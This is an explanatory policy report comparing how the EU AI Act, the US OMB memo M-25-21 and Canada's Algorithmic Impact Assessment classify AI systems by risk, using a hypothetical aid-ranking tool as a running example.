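Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritise emergencies, or triage patients in emergency care. The European Commission's examples include an assistant that analyses a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker judge how severe it is. The assistant is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

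A tool that transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out relevant keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The legal distinction is clear, but in practice highlighting keywords might differ very little from classifying the call. If the transcript highlights "chest pain" but not "dizzy since Tuesday", the call-taker gets a strong hint about severity.

The Commission's wildfire examples place similar systems in three groups. A system that models how a fire may spread is not on the list of high-risk uses. A system that helps analysts decide where to place firefighters in advance is on the list but can qualify for an exception, because the analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the priorities. A system that gives a clear recommendation on where to send staff is high-risk. All three could use the same fire model, and a provider might move its product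 from the second group to the third just by rewording the advice it displays.

### The exceptions, and why profiling removes them

A provider can exempt a system listed in Annex III if it meets any one of four conditions. The first is that the system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents. The second is that it improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by making a report's wording clearer. The third is that it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review. The fourth is that it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

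Under all of these conditions, the system should not materially influence the decision, and the European Commission interprets them narrowly. A system that scores or ranks applications does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends what to do in a specific case does more than prepare for a decision.

The Commission considers a chatbot high-risk if it helps staff who handle benefit claims by answering legal questions about whether a particular applicant should receive care benefits, because its answers influence the decision. A chatbot that answers the same staff's questions about facts such as the applicant's age qualifies for an exception.

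Other exemptions in the draft look too generous. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. But most offices will buy such a tool so that staff can read less, and if a summary leaves out a diagnosis, the case handler may never find it. The Commission would also exempt translation tools on the grounds that translation is not decisive for eligibility, but a mistranslated sentence about an applicant's income could well decide a claim.

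The provider makes this assessment itself. It must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask for the reasoning, reclassify the system and impose penalties if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. A provider saves money by claiming an exception, so a deployer has good reason to check the claim before buying. Since the 2026 amendment the database entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons, so the deployer should ask the provider for the written assessment.

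An AI system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exceptions. In EU law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, economic situation or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age and income to predict who will need help is. Most systems that score people therefore do not qualify for an exception, including any that scores benefit claimants on their personal circumstances.

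The rule can also apply to systems whose providers did not have profiling in mind. The Commission describes a recruitment tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. The tool might have qualified for the third exception, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. This is profiling, so the tool stays high-risk.

Profiling removes the exceptions only for a system that is already on the list. A system that a shop uses to profile its customers and send them personalised offers is not on the list, so the profiling does not make it high-risk.

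### When a general-purpose tool becomes high-risk

A chatbot that can write letters, check code and rank benefit claims is harder to classify than a tool sold to benefits offices for assessing claims, because its intended purpose is less clear. The European Commission therefore considers everything the provider has published about the system. If those materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats such uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee. Excluding claim assessment in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's sales brochure shows the chatbot assessing a claim.

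Providers can therefore either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly exclude high-risk uses in all their materials. The second option is much cheaper, so many will probably take it.

An AI provider's customers may take on the provider's legal duties. Suppose a benefits office sets up a chatbot to rank claims, although the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded that use. The office has changed the chatbot's intended purpose and made it high-risk, so under Article 25 the office takes on the duties of a provider. The same applies to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

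The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council requires the original provider to help the new one by sharing technical documentation, explaining the system's known limitations and giving access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. That is fair to the original provider, but the benefits office must then document and test a model it did not build, with no right to the information it needs.

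The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully clarify whether an office has changed a chatbot's purpose if one employee starts pasting claims into it without telling anyone. Until then, a deployer would be wise to check which uses the provider has excluded before using a tool for a new purpose, and to tell staff about those exclusions.

### Why the rules will apply later than planned

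The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

They gave two main reasons. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. They argued that applying the rules anyway would have made compliance much more expensive than expected.

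The standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, the provider has to decide for itself what is good enough, and the regulator may disagree.

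The case against the delay is that it shifts the burden from providers to the people their systems assess. Standards make compliance easier to prove, but a provider can test a benefits system for errors without them. The delay also rewards lateness, because providers will be able to make the same argument again if the remaining standards are not ready by the end of 2027. The law firm William Fry noted in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the timing was awkward, since the guidance industry had been asking for arrived in the same week as the postponement.

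For public services, the delay can be longer than sixteen months. If a system is already in use when the rules start to apply, they generally cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The amendment kept that deadline but gave authorities more time to put systems into use and still qualify for it. A benefits system put into use in November 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable, but now has about two years and nine months.

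Private organisations using an unchanged system have no such final date. The grace period also covers a whole model line, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply can go on selling identical units afterwards.

The delay may still have been the better choice, because rules that nobody is ready to enforce protect people poorly, and staff can end up treating a rushed assessment as a form to fill in and forget. But an authority that wants to use a high-risk system in 2027, before the rules apply, can ask for the same tests and documents in its contract with the provider.

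### The household-ranking tool in and outside the EU

Suppose first that an EU public authority runs the household-ranking tool to distribute its own social assistance. The model infers need from registration data, so it is an AI system, and it is not part of a regulated product. It is meant to rank people for an essential public benefit, which matches point 5(a) and closely resembles the home-care example. The households are displaced, but the tool does not assess their asylum claims or the risk they pose, so the migration list does not apply.

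The tool is high-risk, and the draft guidelines leave little room to argue otherwise. The staff member's approval and the appeals line do not change this. Ranking involves evaluating each case, so it is not just preparatory work. The tool also predicts people's needs from their personal data, which is profiling, so no exception is available.

Suppose a charity runs the same tool in a country outside the EU, with its own money. The AI Act does not apply to the charity if it is also based outside the EU and nobody uses the results in the EU. Article 2 of the Act also covers deployers established in the EU, such as a charity with its headquarters in Brussels.

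Even then, the tool would not be high-risk, because point 5(a) covers only public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The European Commission reads this as including a private organisation if an authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. On that reading, a charity that voluntarily runs its own programme is not acting on an authority's behalf.

So the tool goes from high-risk to unlisted, although the 40,000 households, the model and its mistakes are the same. Distance from Europe only partly explains the change. Point 5(a) also would not cover a charity in Lyon that used the same tool to rank displaced families for help funded by its own donations.

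Some of the protection could still apply in two cases. If an EU authority hired the charity to distribute the authority's own aid, the charity would be acting on the authority's behalf. If the tool's provider also sold it to public authorities in the EU for the same purpose, the provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements for that product, and the charity could ask for the same version and its documentation. If neither case applies, the charity has no legal reason to treat the tool as high-risk and has to rely on its own judgement or its donors' rules.

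### Is a fixed list a good idea?

The main advantage of a fixed list is that a provider can usually find out early in a project whether its system will be high-risk, and the answer should be the same in every member state. The classification is also hard to dispute, because under the European Commission's reading, no one separately assesses whether a listed system really poses a significant risk, beyond applying the exceptions and the profiling rule. A company therefore can't avoid the classification by promising that its benefits system is unusually accurate. If evaluators had to judge each system's risk from scratch, such promises would probably often succeed, because the company knows the system best and has the most to gain.

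But context has little effect on how the list classifies a system. A system that divides care hours among thirty people in one town is in the same class as one that decides unemployment claims for a whole country. The charity's ranking is not on the list, though a mistake in it could harm a family more than a mistake by either of those systems. A list also reflects the uses lawmakers had in mind when they wrote it, so a harmful new use may spread for years before it appears on the list.

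The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add, amend or remove uses without new legislation. It can also change the four exceptions to the list. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

This answers part of the objection, because the Commission could respond to a new kind of benefits system fairly quickly if it chose to. But under Article 7 it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as for the uses already listed. Charitable aid might fit under essential services, but adding a ninth area would require new legislation. Someone must also first notice the harm and collect evidence of it, which is hardest where no rule requires anyone to register the system or assess its effects.

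The list works best as a minimum. Evaluators can assume that any use on it deserves extra scrutiny and start checking the system. If a use isn't listed, they still have to find out who a mistake would harm and how badly.

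## How do US federal agencies decide that a use is high-impact?

US federal agencies first ask how far a decision rests on the AI's output. If staff reach their decisions on other grounds, the agency can decide that the system is not high-impact, even when the decisions are serious. Under EU law, by contrast, a benefits system stays high-risk even if a person approves every decision.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, defines the test in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo usually called M-25-21. OMB's previous memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), divided the uses that needed extra care into rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. M-25-21 merged these into one high-impact class and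 kept many of the safeguards.

M-25-21 was still in force on 27 August 2026, the date of the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM's) *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM told agencies in that guidance to follow M-25-21 wherever the two conflicted. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its high-impact rules.

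### What makes an output a principal basis?

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to programmes such as education, housing, credit and employment
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
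- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive government information

A tool that assigns meeting rooms is not high-impact because it affects none of these interests, even though its output may be the whole basis of a decision. A tool that finds a patient's old records is not high-impact either if it helps a doctor choose a treatment without being a principal basis for the choice. OMB does not define "principal", but the "a" in "a principal basis" suggests that an output can count even when the decision has other grounds.

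OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Agencies therefore have to work out what a human reviewer must do for the AI's output to no longer be a principal basis.

OPM gives the most detailed answer, in guidance that it wrote in consultation with OMB but that covers only hiring and is not an official OMB ruling. Under this guidance, an agency should ask what actually justifies a decision. If an official examines the underlying documents and would reach the same result from them alone, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice simply accept the output, it is a principal basis, whatever the written procedure says.

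Suppose a tool recommends rejecting a job applicant for having too little experience. An official who opens the application, adds up the applicant's experience from the dates listed and records the total as the reason has justified the rejection independently. If the official's note only repeats the tool's explanation, OPM would treat the use as high-impact.

This test is better than asking whether a human signs off, because the Dutch tax authorities could have answered yes to that question. It is also harder to apply before deployment, because it depends on what officials do on an ordinary busy day, and no records of that exist yet. To address this, OPM's model form commits the agency to revisiting its answer if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described.

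### The presumed uses, and three ways round the rules

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments of people for law enforcement and immigration, biometric identification in public places, federal hiring, and decisions on critical federal benefits. Translation is on the list when it directly informs an agency decision, whereas the European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt translation tools used in benefit claims. Agencies must also apply the definition of high-impact to uses that aren't on the list.

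The wording of OMB's presumption is slightly circular. OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is the point an agency is likely to dispute. The 2024 presumption was broader and covered listed uses that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. OPM's reading avoids the circularity by requiring agencies to treat a listed use as high-impact unless documented facts show that it does not meet the definition.

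To rebut the presumption, an official writes to the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official in charge of its AI policy, to explain why the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer must give OMB this explanation on request and can reverse the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary with its reasons, as far as law and policy allow. Under the 2024 memo, only the Chief AI Officer could make this determination, based on a risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days.

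A waiver leaves the use in the high-impact class but removes one or more of the required safeguards. To grant one, the Chief AI Officer must conclude, from a risk assessment of that particular system, that a safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. They cannot delegate the decision, and they must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

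Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. People must be able to choose whether to take part where possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could interpret "limited" broadly.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

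Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required safeguards, such as testing and an impact assessment, for every high-impact use. They had to stop any use that did not meet the requirements. This was a large task, as agencies reported 3,611 AI uses of all kinds for 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

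For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs showed the most progress, filling in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. The deadline may well have worked as intended in those cases, since a tool that isn't ready should leave service, but the change of status alone does not show what was wrong with them.

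NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had retired one high-impact use and had two left, with no information about an appeal process for either.

Agencies have removed the high-impact label from some AI tools that are still in use. The Energy Department reclassified two deployed tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The Energy Department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

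The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. The Small Business Administration's result can be explained by how little AI it used. It had paused its AI use in March 2025 and a year later was running only seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It had also published its first inventory only in March 2026, so there was little earlier record to compare.

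The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security's silence mattered most to the outside experts FedScoop interviewed. The department's deployed tools included Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph a person and search a database for a biometric match. For more than three months after the deadline, the public could not tell whether such tools met the rules or should have been switched off.

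### Homeland Security's downgrades

The department published its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found that several uses had changed class or status, at agencies including Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

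| Tool | Change | What the department published |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | No reason, and CBP erased the risk management entries it had filled in earlier |
| Consular Consolidated Database, used in screening visa applications | The same downgrade | A reason: it works as an advanced search function, and its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision |
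| ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis | Deployed to pilot | No reason, and ICE removed the risk management entries, which had all read "in-progress" |
| TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | No reason, but new information about its safeguards |

The CBP entry is the most troubling. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the decision that most needed explaining was explained the least. Deleting the earlier risk work has no benefit if that work was sound, and if it was unsound, readers need to know what CBP got wrong.

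The visa database at least has a stated reason, though an incomplete one. Officers use the tool with facial recognition to detect fraud. A face match suggesting that an applicant once used another name could be the main reason for a refusal, and an officer may have no simple way to check it. A search that returns the applicant's old file is easy to defend as a convenience.

ICE's plate reader had been operational since September 2025, about ten months before the agency listed it as a pilot. That is hard to reconcile with an exemption meant for small, short trials, and drivers have little chance to opt out of being recorded. Another of ICE's status entries was also unreliable. The January inventory listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July inventory showed that it had gone live in June 2025.

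### Who gains from a lower classification?

The agency that wants to use an AI tool also decides whether the stricter rules for high-impact AI apply to it. OMB encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a tool's mission outcome accept its risks. Chief AI Officers can overrule a classification, but they must also promote AI adoption. An independent reviewer inside the agency has to examine the impact assessment, but only if the agency has classified the use as high-impact. If the agency decides that a use is not high-impact, no outside body has to approve that decision.

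An agency can also avoid all the safeguards more easily than it can waive one. A waiver requires a decision by the Chief AI Officer, a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. Rebutting the presumption that a use is high-impact requires a written explanation from an appropriate official, and then none of the requirements apply. Unsurprisingly, FedScoop found hardly any waivers. One of the few was for a Los Alamos National Laboratory document search tool that the Energy Department had classed as not high-impact anyway.

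The Department of Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. The share was 23 percent at Homeland Security, 36 percent at the Justice Department and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs. Some difference is to be expected, because the departments do different work and Veterans Affairs runs hospitals. But Health and Human Services had marked four uses as rights- or safety-impacting the year before, and none of those four was in the high-impact class.

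One of the four was a system to help staff work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from federal care. In 2024 the department wrote that the AI would recommend which reports to prioritise. In a very similar entry for 2025, it described only extracting data and checking that forms were complete, and concluded that the outputs were not a principal basis for decisions. The lower classification may be right if the system no longer prioritises reports, but if the department only stopped mentioning this, a software error could still leave a child in danger waiting. The department's explanation is about two sentences long, and an outsider cannot tell from it which happened.

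The department also planned to have generative AI read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". It did not list this use even as presumed high-impact, although an applicant whose essay scores badly may never get a careful reading.

Agencies could deliberately misclassify tools with little risk, and the public would struggle to notice, though none of this proves that they are doing so. M-25-21 has no penalty for a wrong classification, whereas a company that misclassifies its system to avoid the EU's rules risks a penalty from a regulator.

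### The case that agencies were too cautious

Some of the first classifications were probably too broad. Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blames their employees' incentives, because someone who tries a new tool risks accusations of misuse while others get the benefits of faster hiring. Excessive caution can also prolong federal hiring, which takes 87 days on average against a target of 80.

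Both incentives can exist in the same agency. A junior official may choose the higher class to protect themselves, and a programme manager with a deadline may later push for the lower one. The Copilot tools at Oak Ridge fit Starr's account fairly well. They are general office software, and most of their output, such as a tidier email, isn't used to make decisions about anyone's rights. The first label may have been a mistake, but the Energy Department could have briefly said so.

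Beyond correcting such mistakes, OPM's guidance treats AI that screens résumés, summarises candidates and supports decisions about them as generally not high-impact, provided officials review the record independently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that such a tool can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. He welcomed the guidance overall because it gave agencies clear instructions.

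His objection is the stronger argument where a tool evaluates individuals. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit anything. A label that is too high takes up an agency's time and adds paperwork, but an applicant may lose a job because of one that is too low, and the applicant has no say in the choice. The independent review that OPM describes also requires traceable evidence and recorded reasons, so an agency that does it properly has already done part of the work that a high-impact label would bring.

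Agencies should still be able to downgrade a use from high-impact, because reviewers would waste time if the category were full of office software. Agencies could make downgrades easier to trust by leaving the old risk records in place and publishing the facts that led to each change.

### Is the household-ranking tool high-impact?

Suppose a US federal agency uses the household-ranking tool to distribute its own emergency aid. The OMB memo applies because the model is AI, and OMB does not exclude systems for being simple. It would not apply to a charity spending its own money. Choosing who gets aid clearly affects access to critical government resources, and decisions on critical federal benefits are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency must still determine whether the ranking is a principal basis for choosing the 10,000 households.

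On the facts given, it almost certainly is. A staff member approves a list that the model has ranked, and nothing suggests that they have any other reason for choosing one household over another. But an official could write to the Chief AI Officer that a person makes the final decision and the ranking only informs it. If the Chief AI Officer accepted this, the memo would no longer require the agency to test the tool, assess its effects or keep the appeals line open.

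OPM's advice on ranking job candidates would make that explanation hard to defend. Each score must trace back to an agreed scoring plan and the candidate's own answers so that the official can confirm it, and a human's certification alone is not enough. The household-ranking tool predicts need from patterns in registration data, and the facts include no scoring plan. By analogy the tool is high-impact, but OPM wrote the advice for hiring, and an aid programme does not have to follow it.

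The agency could try to make the human review genuine, but this is harder for a ranking than for a yes-or-no decision. A staff member who reads one family's file can confirm that the family is in need, but not that it needs help more than the 30,000 families left out. That would require comparing all 40,000 files, which at five minutes each would take one person about 3,333 hours, or 83 working weeks. Few agencies have that much staff time. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who said that government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop.

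It would be more honest for the agency to start with a pilot that ranks 500 households in one district for two months, with the Chief AI Officer's certification and another route to aid for families who opt out. Calling the full distribution a pilot would stretch the exemption badly, because the ranking would decide who gets all the money.

The agency could also replace the model with a published points formula, such as three points for having no shelter and two for each child under five. Staff could then recalculate any score by hand and explain it to a family that phoned to appeal. If people wrote every rule, the formula would not count as AI under M-25-21, and the memo's safeguards would not apply. The agency would still have to check whether the points put the right families first.

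## How do questionnaires turn a system's features into a risk level?

Before a Canadian federal department uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people, it must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The answers add up to a point total that places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines which safeguards the department must apply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, explains the scoring. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

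Canada's rules cover more systems than the American ones do. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it assists or replaces human judgement in a decision that could affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It doesn't have to use AI, and it is covered even if an officer makes the final decision. A points formula written by officials would therefore usually need an assessment, though the US memo would not cover it. A pilot whose results affect real people would usually need an assessment too.

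However, the scoring requirement does not cover systems that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age, or systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly modified since. The Canada Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, is exempt because of its founding law, so it would not have to score a system like the Dutch risk model if it built one.

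### From answers to points

The AIA has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which is what the department has done to manage the risk. The answers to the risk questions produce the raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who built it, who answers for it |
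| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether its results can be explained, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision it makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, how long they last, whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, accuracy and bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures such as data checks, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. These points don't come off the raw score one by one. If a department earns at least 80 percent of them, which means 62 points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. If it earns fewer, it deducts nothing:

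current score = raw score, with 61 mitigation points or fewer

current score = 0.85 × raw score, with 62 or more

The department then converts the current score to a percentage of 169, which determines the level. The published ranges use whole numbers, leaving small gaps, such as between 25 and 26 percent, that are presumably closed by rounding.

A project team fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch to check that the answers match the system it built. The department must publish the final version and update it if the system's functions or scope change.

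### What each level requires

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, two independent reports | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

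The peer review rules come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That text also requires a plain-language notice to the public at Level II and above and more detailed public documentation at Level III and above.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the human final decision and the special approvals at Levels III and IV. It added approval by an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of the programme, at the two lower levels. It also said that a human at the higher levels should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness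 and be able to override them. This addition is useful because a department could satisfy the 2023 wording with just a signature.

At every risk level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and tell people how to challenge a decision. At Level I, the lowest, no outside expert has to review the system.

### Scoring the household-ranking tool

Suppose a Canadian federal department runs the household-ranking tool, and its project team fills in the AIA. The scores below are invented but plausible.

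| Risk area | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 of 22 | The programme serves people in a vulnerable position |
| System | 8 of 17 | The model predicts need and ranks people |
| Algorithm | 9 of 15 | Staff can't easily explain a household's rank |
| Decision | 4 of 8 | The ranking supports decisions about aid |
| Impact | 30 of 52 | A family may lose help it badly needs |
| Data | 26 of 55 | The register holds personal details of 40,000 households |

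The raw score is 12 + 8 + 9 + 4 + 30 + 26 = 89. The team earns 58 mitigation points, or 75 percent, so there is no deduction. Since 89 ÷ 169 is 52.7 percent, the tool is at Level III. A human must make the final decision, and the deputy head must approve the launch.

Small changes to the answers can lower the risk level. Suppose the team says it doesn't know how long the harm from a wrong ranking would last or whether it could be reversed. The Secretariat tells teams to "select the lowest score option for the question" when they don't know the answer. If that takes three points off each answer, the raw score falls to 83, or 49.1 percent, and the ranking tool drops to Level II.

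Alternatively, the team could keep its original answers about harm and improve its mitigation score. It might consult one more group and document one more data check, for four extra points. It now has 62 and gets the full deduction:

0.85 × 89 = 75.65, and 75.65 ÷ 169 = 44.8 percent

The result is again Level II. In both cases the department would no longer need the deputy head's approval, and under the 2023 text it could also remove the staff member who approves the list. The extra data check may have slightly improved the ranking, but not knowing whether harm is reversible has made no one safer.

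The instruction about unknown answers is the worst feature of the scoring, because on the risk questions a team that investigates possible harms can end up with a higher level than one that doesn't. Giving unknown risks the highest score, or at least a middling one, would encourage teams to investigate. The instruction does make sense for the mitigation questions, where a team shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm.

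### What goes wrong when points are added

Answers such as "moderate" and "very high" are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Adding them requires someone to decide how much worse each step is, and that choice can change which of two systems ranks as riskier. If low, moderate, high and very high impacts are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, a system with three moderate impacts scores 6, and one with a very high impact and a low one scores 5. If they are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points instead, the scores are 6 and 9, so the second system ranks as riskier. Neither scale is obviously wrong. The Secretariat weights its questions by how much risk they introduce, which is reasonable, but the weighting is as much a value judgement as a measurement.

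Adding the scores also lets good answers in one area offset terrible ones in another. A system with the worst possible answers about the decision and its impact would score 8 + 52 = 60 points in those areas. If it also scored the maximum for the project, it would have 82 points, or 48.5 percent, which is still Level II. A real system would almost certainly get the few extra points needed for Level III. But it would need about 47 points on top of the 82 to reach Level IV, which is over half of the points available for the system, the algorithm and the data.

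This matters most for simple tools. A short formula that a department developed itself, with little data and no learning, may be unable to reach the top risk level however badly it can hurt people. The Data area carries more points than the Impact area. Data problems deserve attention because they cause many bad decisions, but a family that wrongly loses its income is harmed just as much when the formula uses only four fields.

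The 15 percent deduction for mitigation can lower a system by one level at most, and a system that scores the maximum on every risk question stays at Level IV. However, departments can earn points toward the deduction for things they must do anyway. They get points for appeals procedures, for example, although the directive already requires them to offer people a way to challenge decisions. A written procedure can also earn points before anyone has tried to use it. The sharp cut-off makes these problems worse, because a system with 62 points gets the full deduction from its raw score and one with 61 gets none. A team just short of the threshold therefore has a strong reason to look for one more measure that earns points.

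A questionnaire can also count the same fact more than once. Personal information about health or displacement can raise the scores for personal data, security classification and effects on privacy. If each score rises by three points, one fact about the register adds nine, or 5.3 percentage points. That would have been enough on its own to move the household-ranking tool across a boundary. Some repetition is defensible because sensitive data can cause several kinds of harm, but the designers have to check which scores tend to rise together. Otherwise they will give some facts extra weight without meaning to.

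### Why risk grids can be worse than guessing

Many organisations avoid long questionnaires and place each risk on a grid of likelihood and severity, as the UK toolkit does with its scores from 1 to 25. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

An organisation that rates risks on a grid of likelihood and severity can end up dealing with a smaller risk before a larger one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as high. Risk A has a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.55, so it is high on both and gets the top rating. Risk B has a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.95, so it is high on only one and gets a medium rating. But the expected harm, which is likelihood times severity, is 0.30 for A and 0.43 for B.

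The errors are worst when more harmful events are rarer, which is common. Suppose that likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75. A risk that scores 0.375 on both scales gets a low rating, with an expected harm of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.10 and a harm of 0.65 gets a medium rating, with an expected harm of 0.065. Every medium risk that fits this pattern has a smaller expected harm than every low one. Cox called grids "worse than useless" in this situation, because tossing a coin would give better results than trusting the grid.

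Finer grids produce smaller errors, and Cox set out conditions a grid should meet to keep at least its top and bottom ratings from being confused with each other. Grids are also useful because they require a team to say how likely and how bad it thinks something is, so colleagues can disagree. A team can do that without multiplying the two numbers or treating a 12 as proof that a risk is worse than a 10.

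### Methods that do not add up points

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, uses triggers for what the company calls sensitive uses. A product team must report a system for further review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any one of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities
- cause physical or psychological injury
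- threaten human rights

One "yes" is enough, and good documentation can't cancel it. The household-ranking tool meets the first trigger, because losing aid can change a family's prospects, and it arguably meets the other two. It also helps that Microsoft's standard calls for a review of the impact assessment before development starts, as Johnson and Heidari (2023) note in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*.

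Triggers barely distinguish between serious cases. Nearly everything a benefits ministry does affects someone's life opportunities. If it used only Microsoft's triggers, most of its systems would go to the same reviewers, who would need another way to decide which to examine first.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing what AI systems may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London drafted a detailed proposal for it, published in 2022. The proposal begins with questions about the system's context. Some answers reveal a "circumstantial risk factor", a feature of the setting that designers can't remove through technical changes alone, and the proposal labels each one major or moderate. For each flagged answer, it identifies the rights the team should examine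 more closely. At a later stage, it uses numbers to help teams rank the harms they have found.

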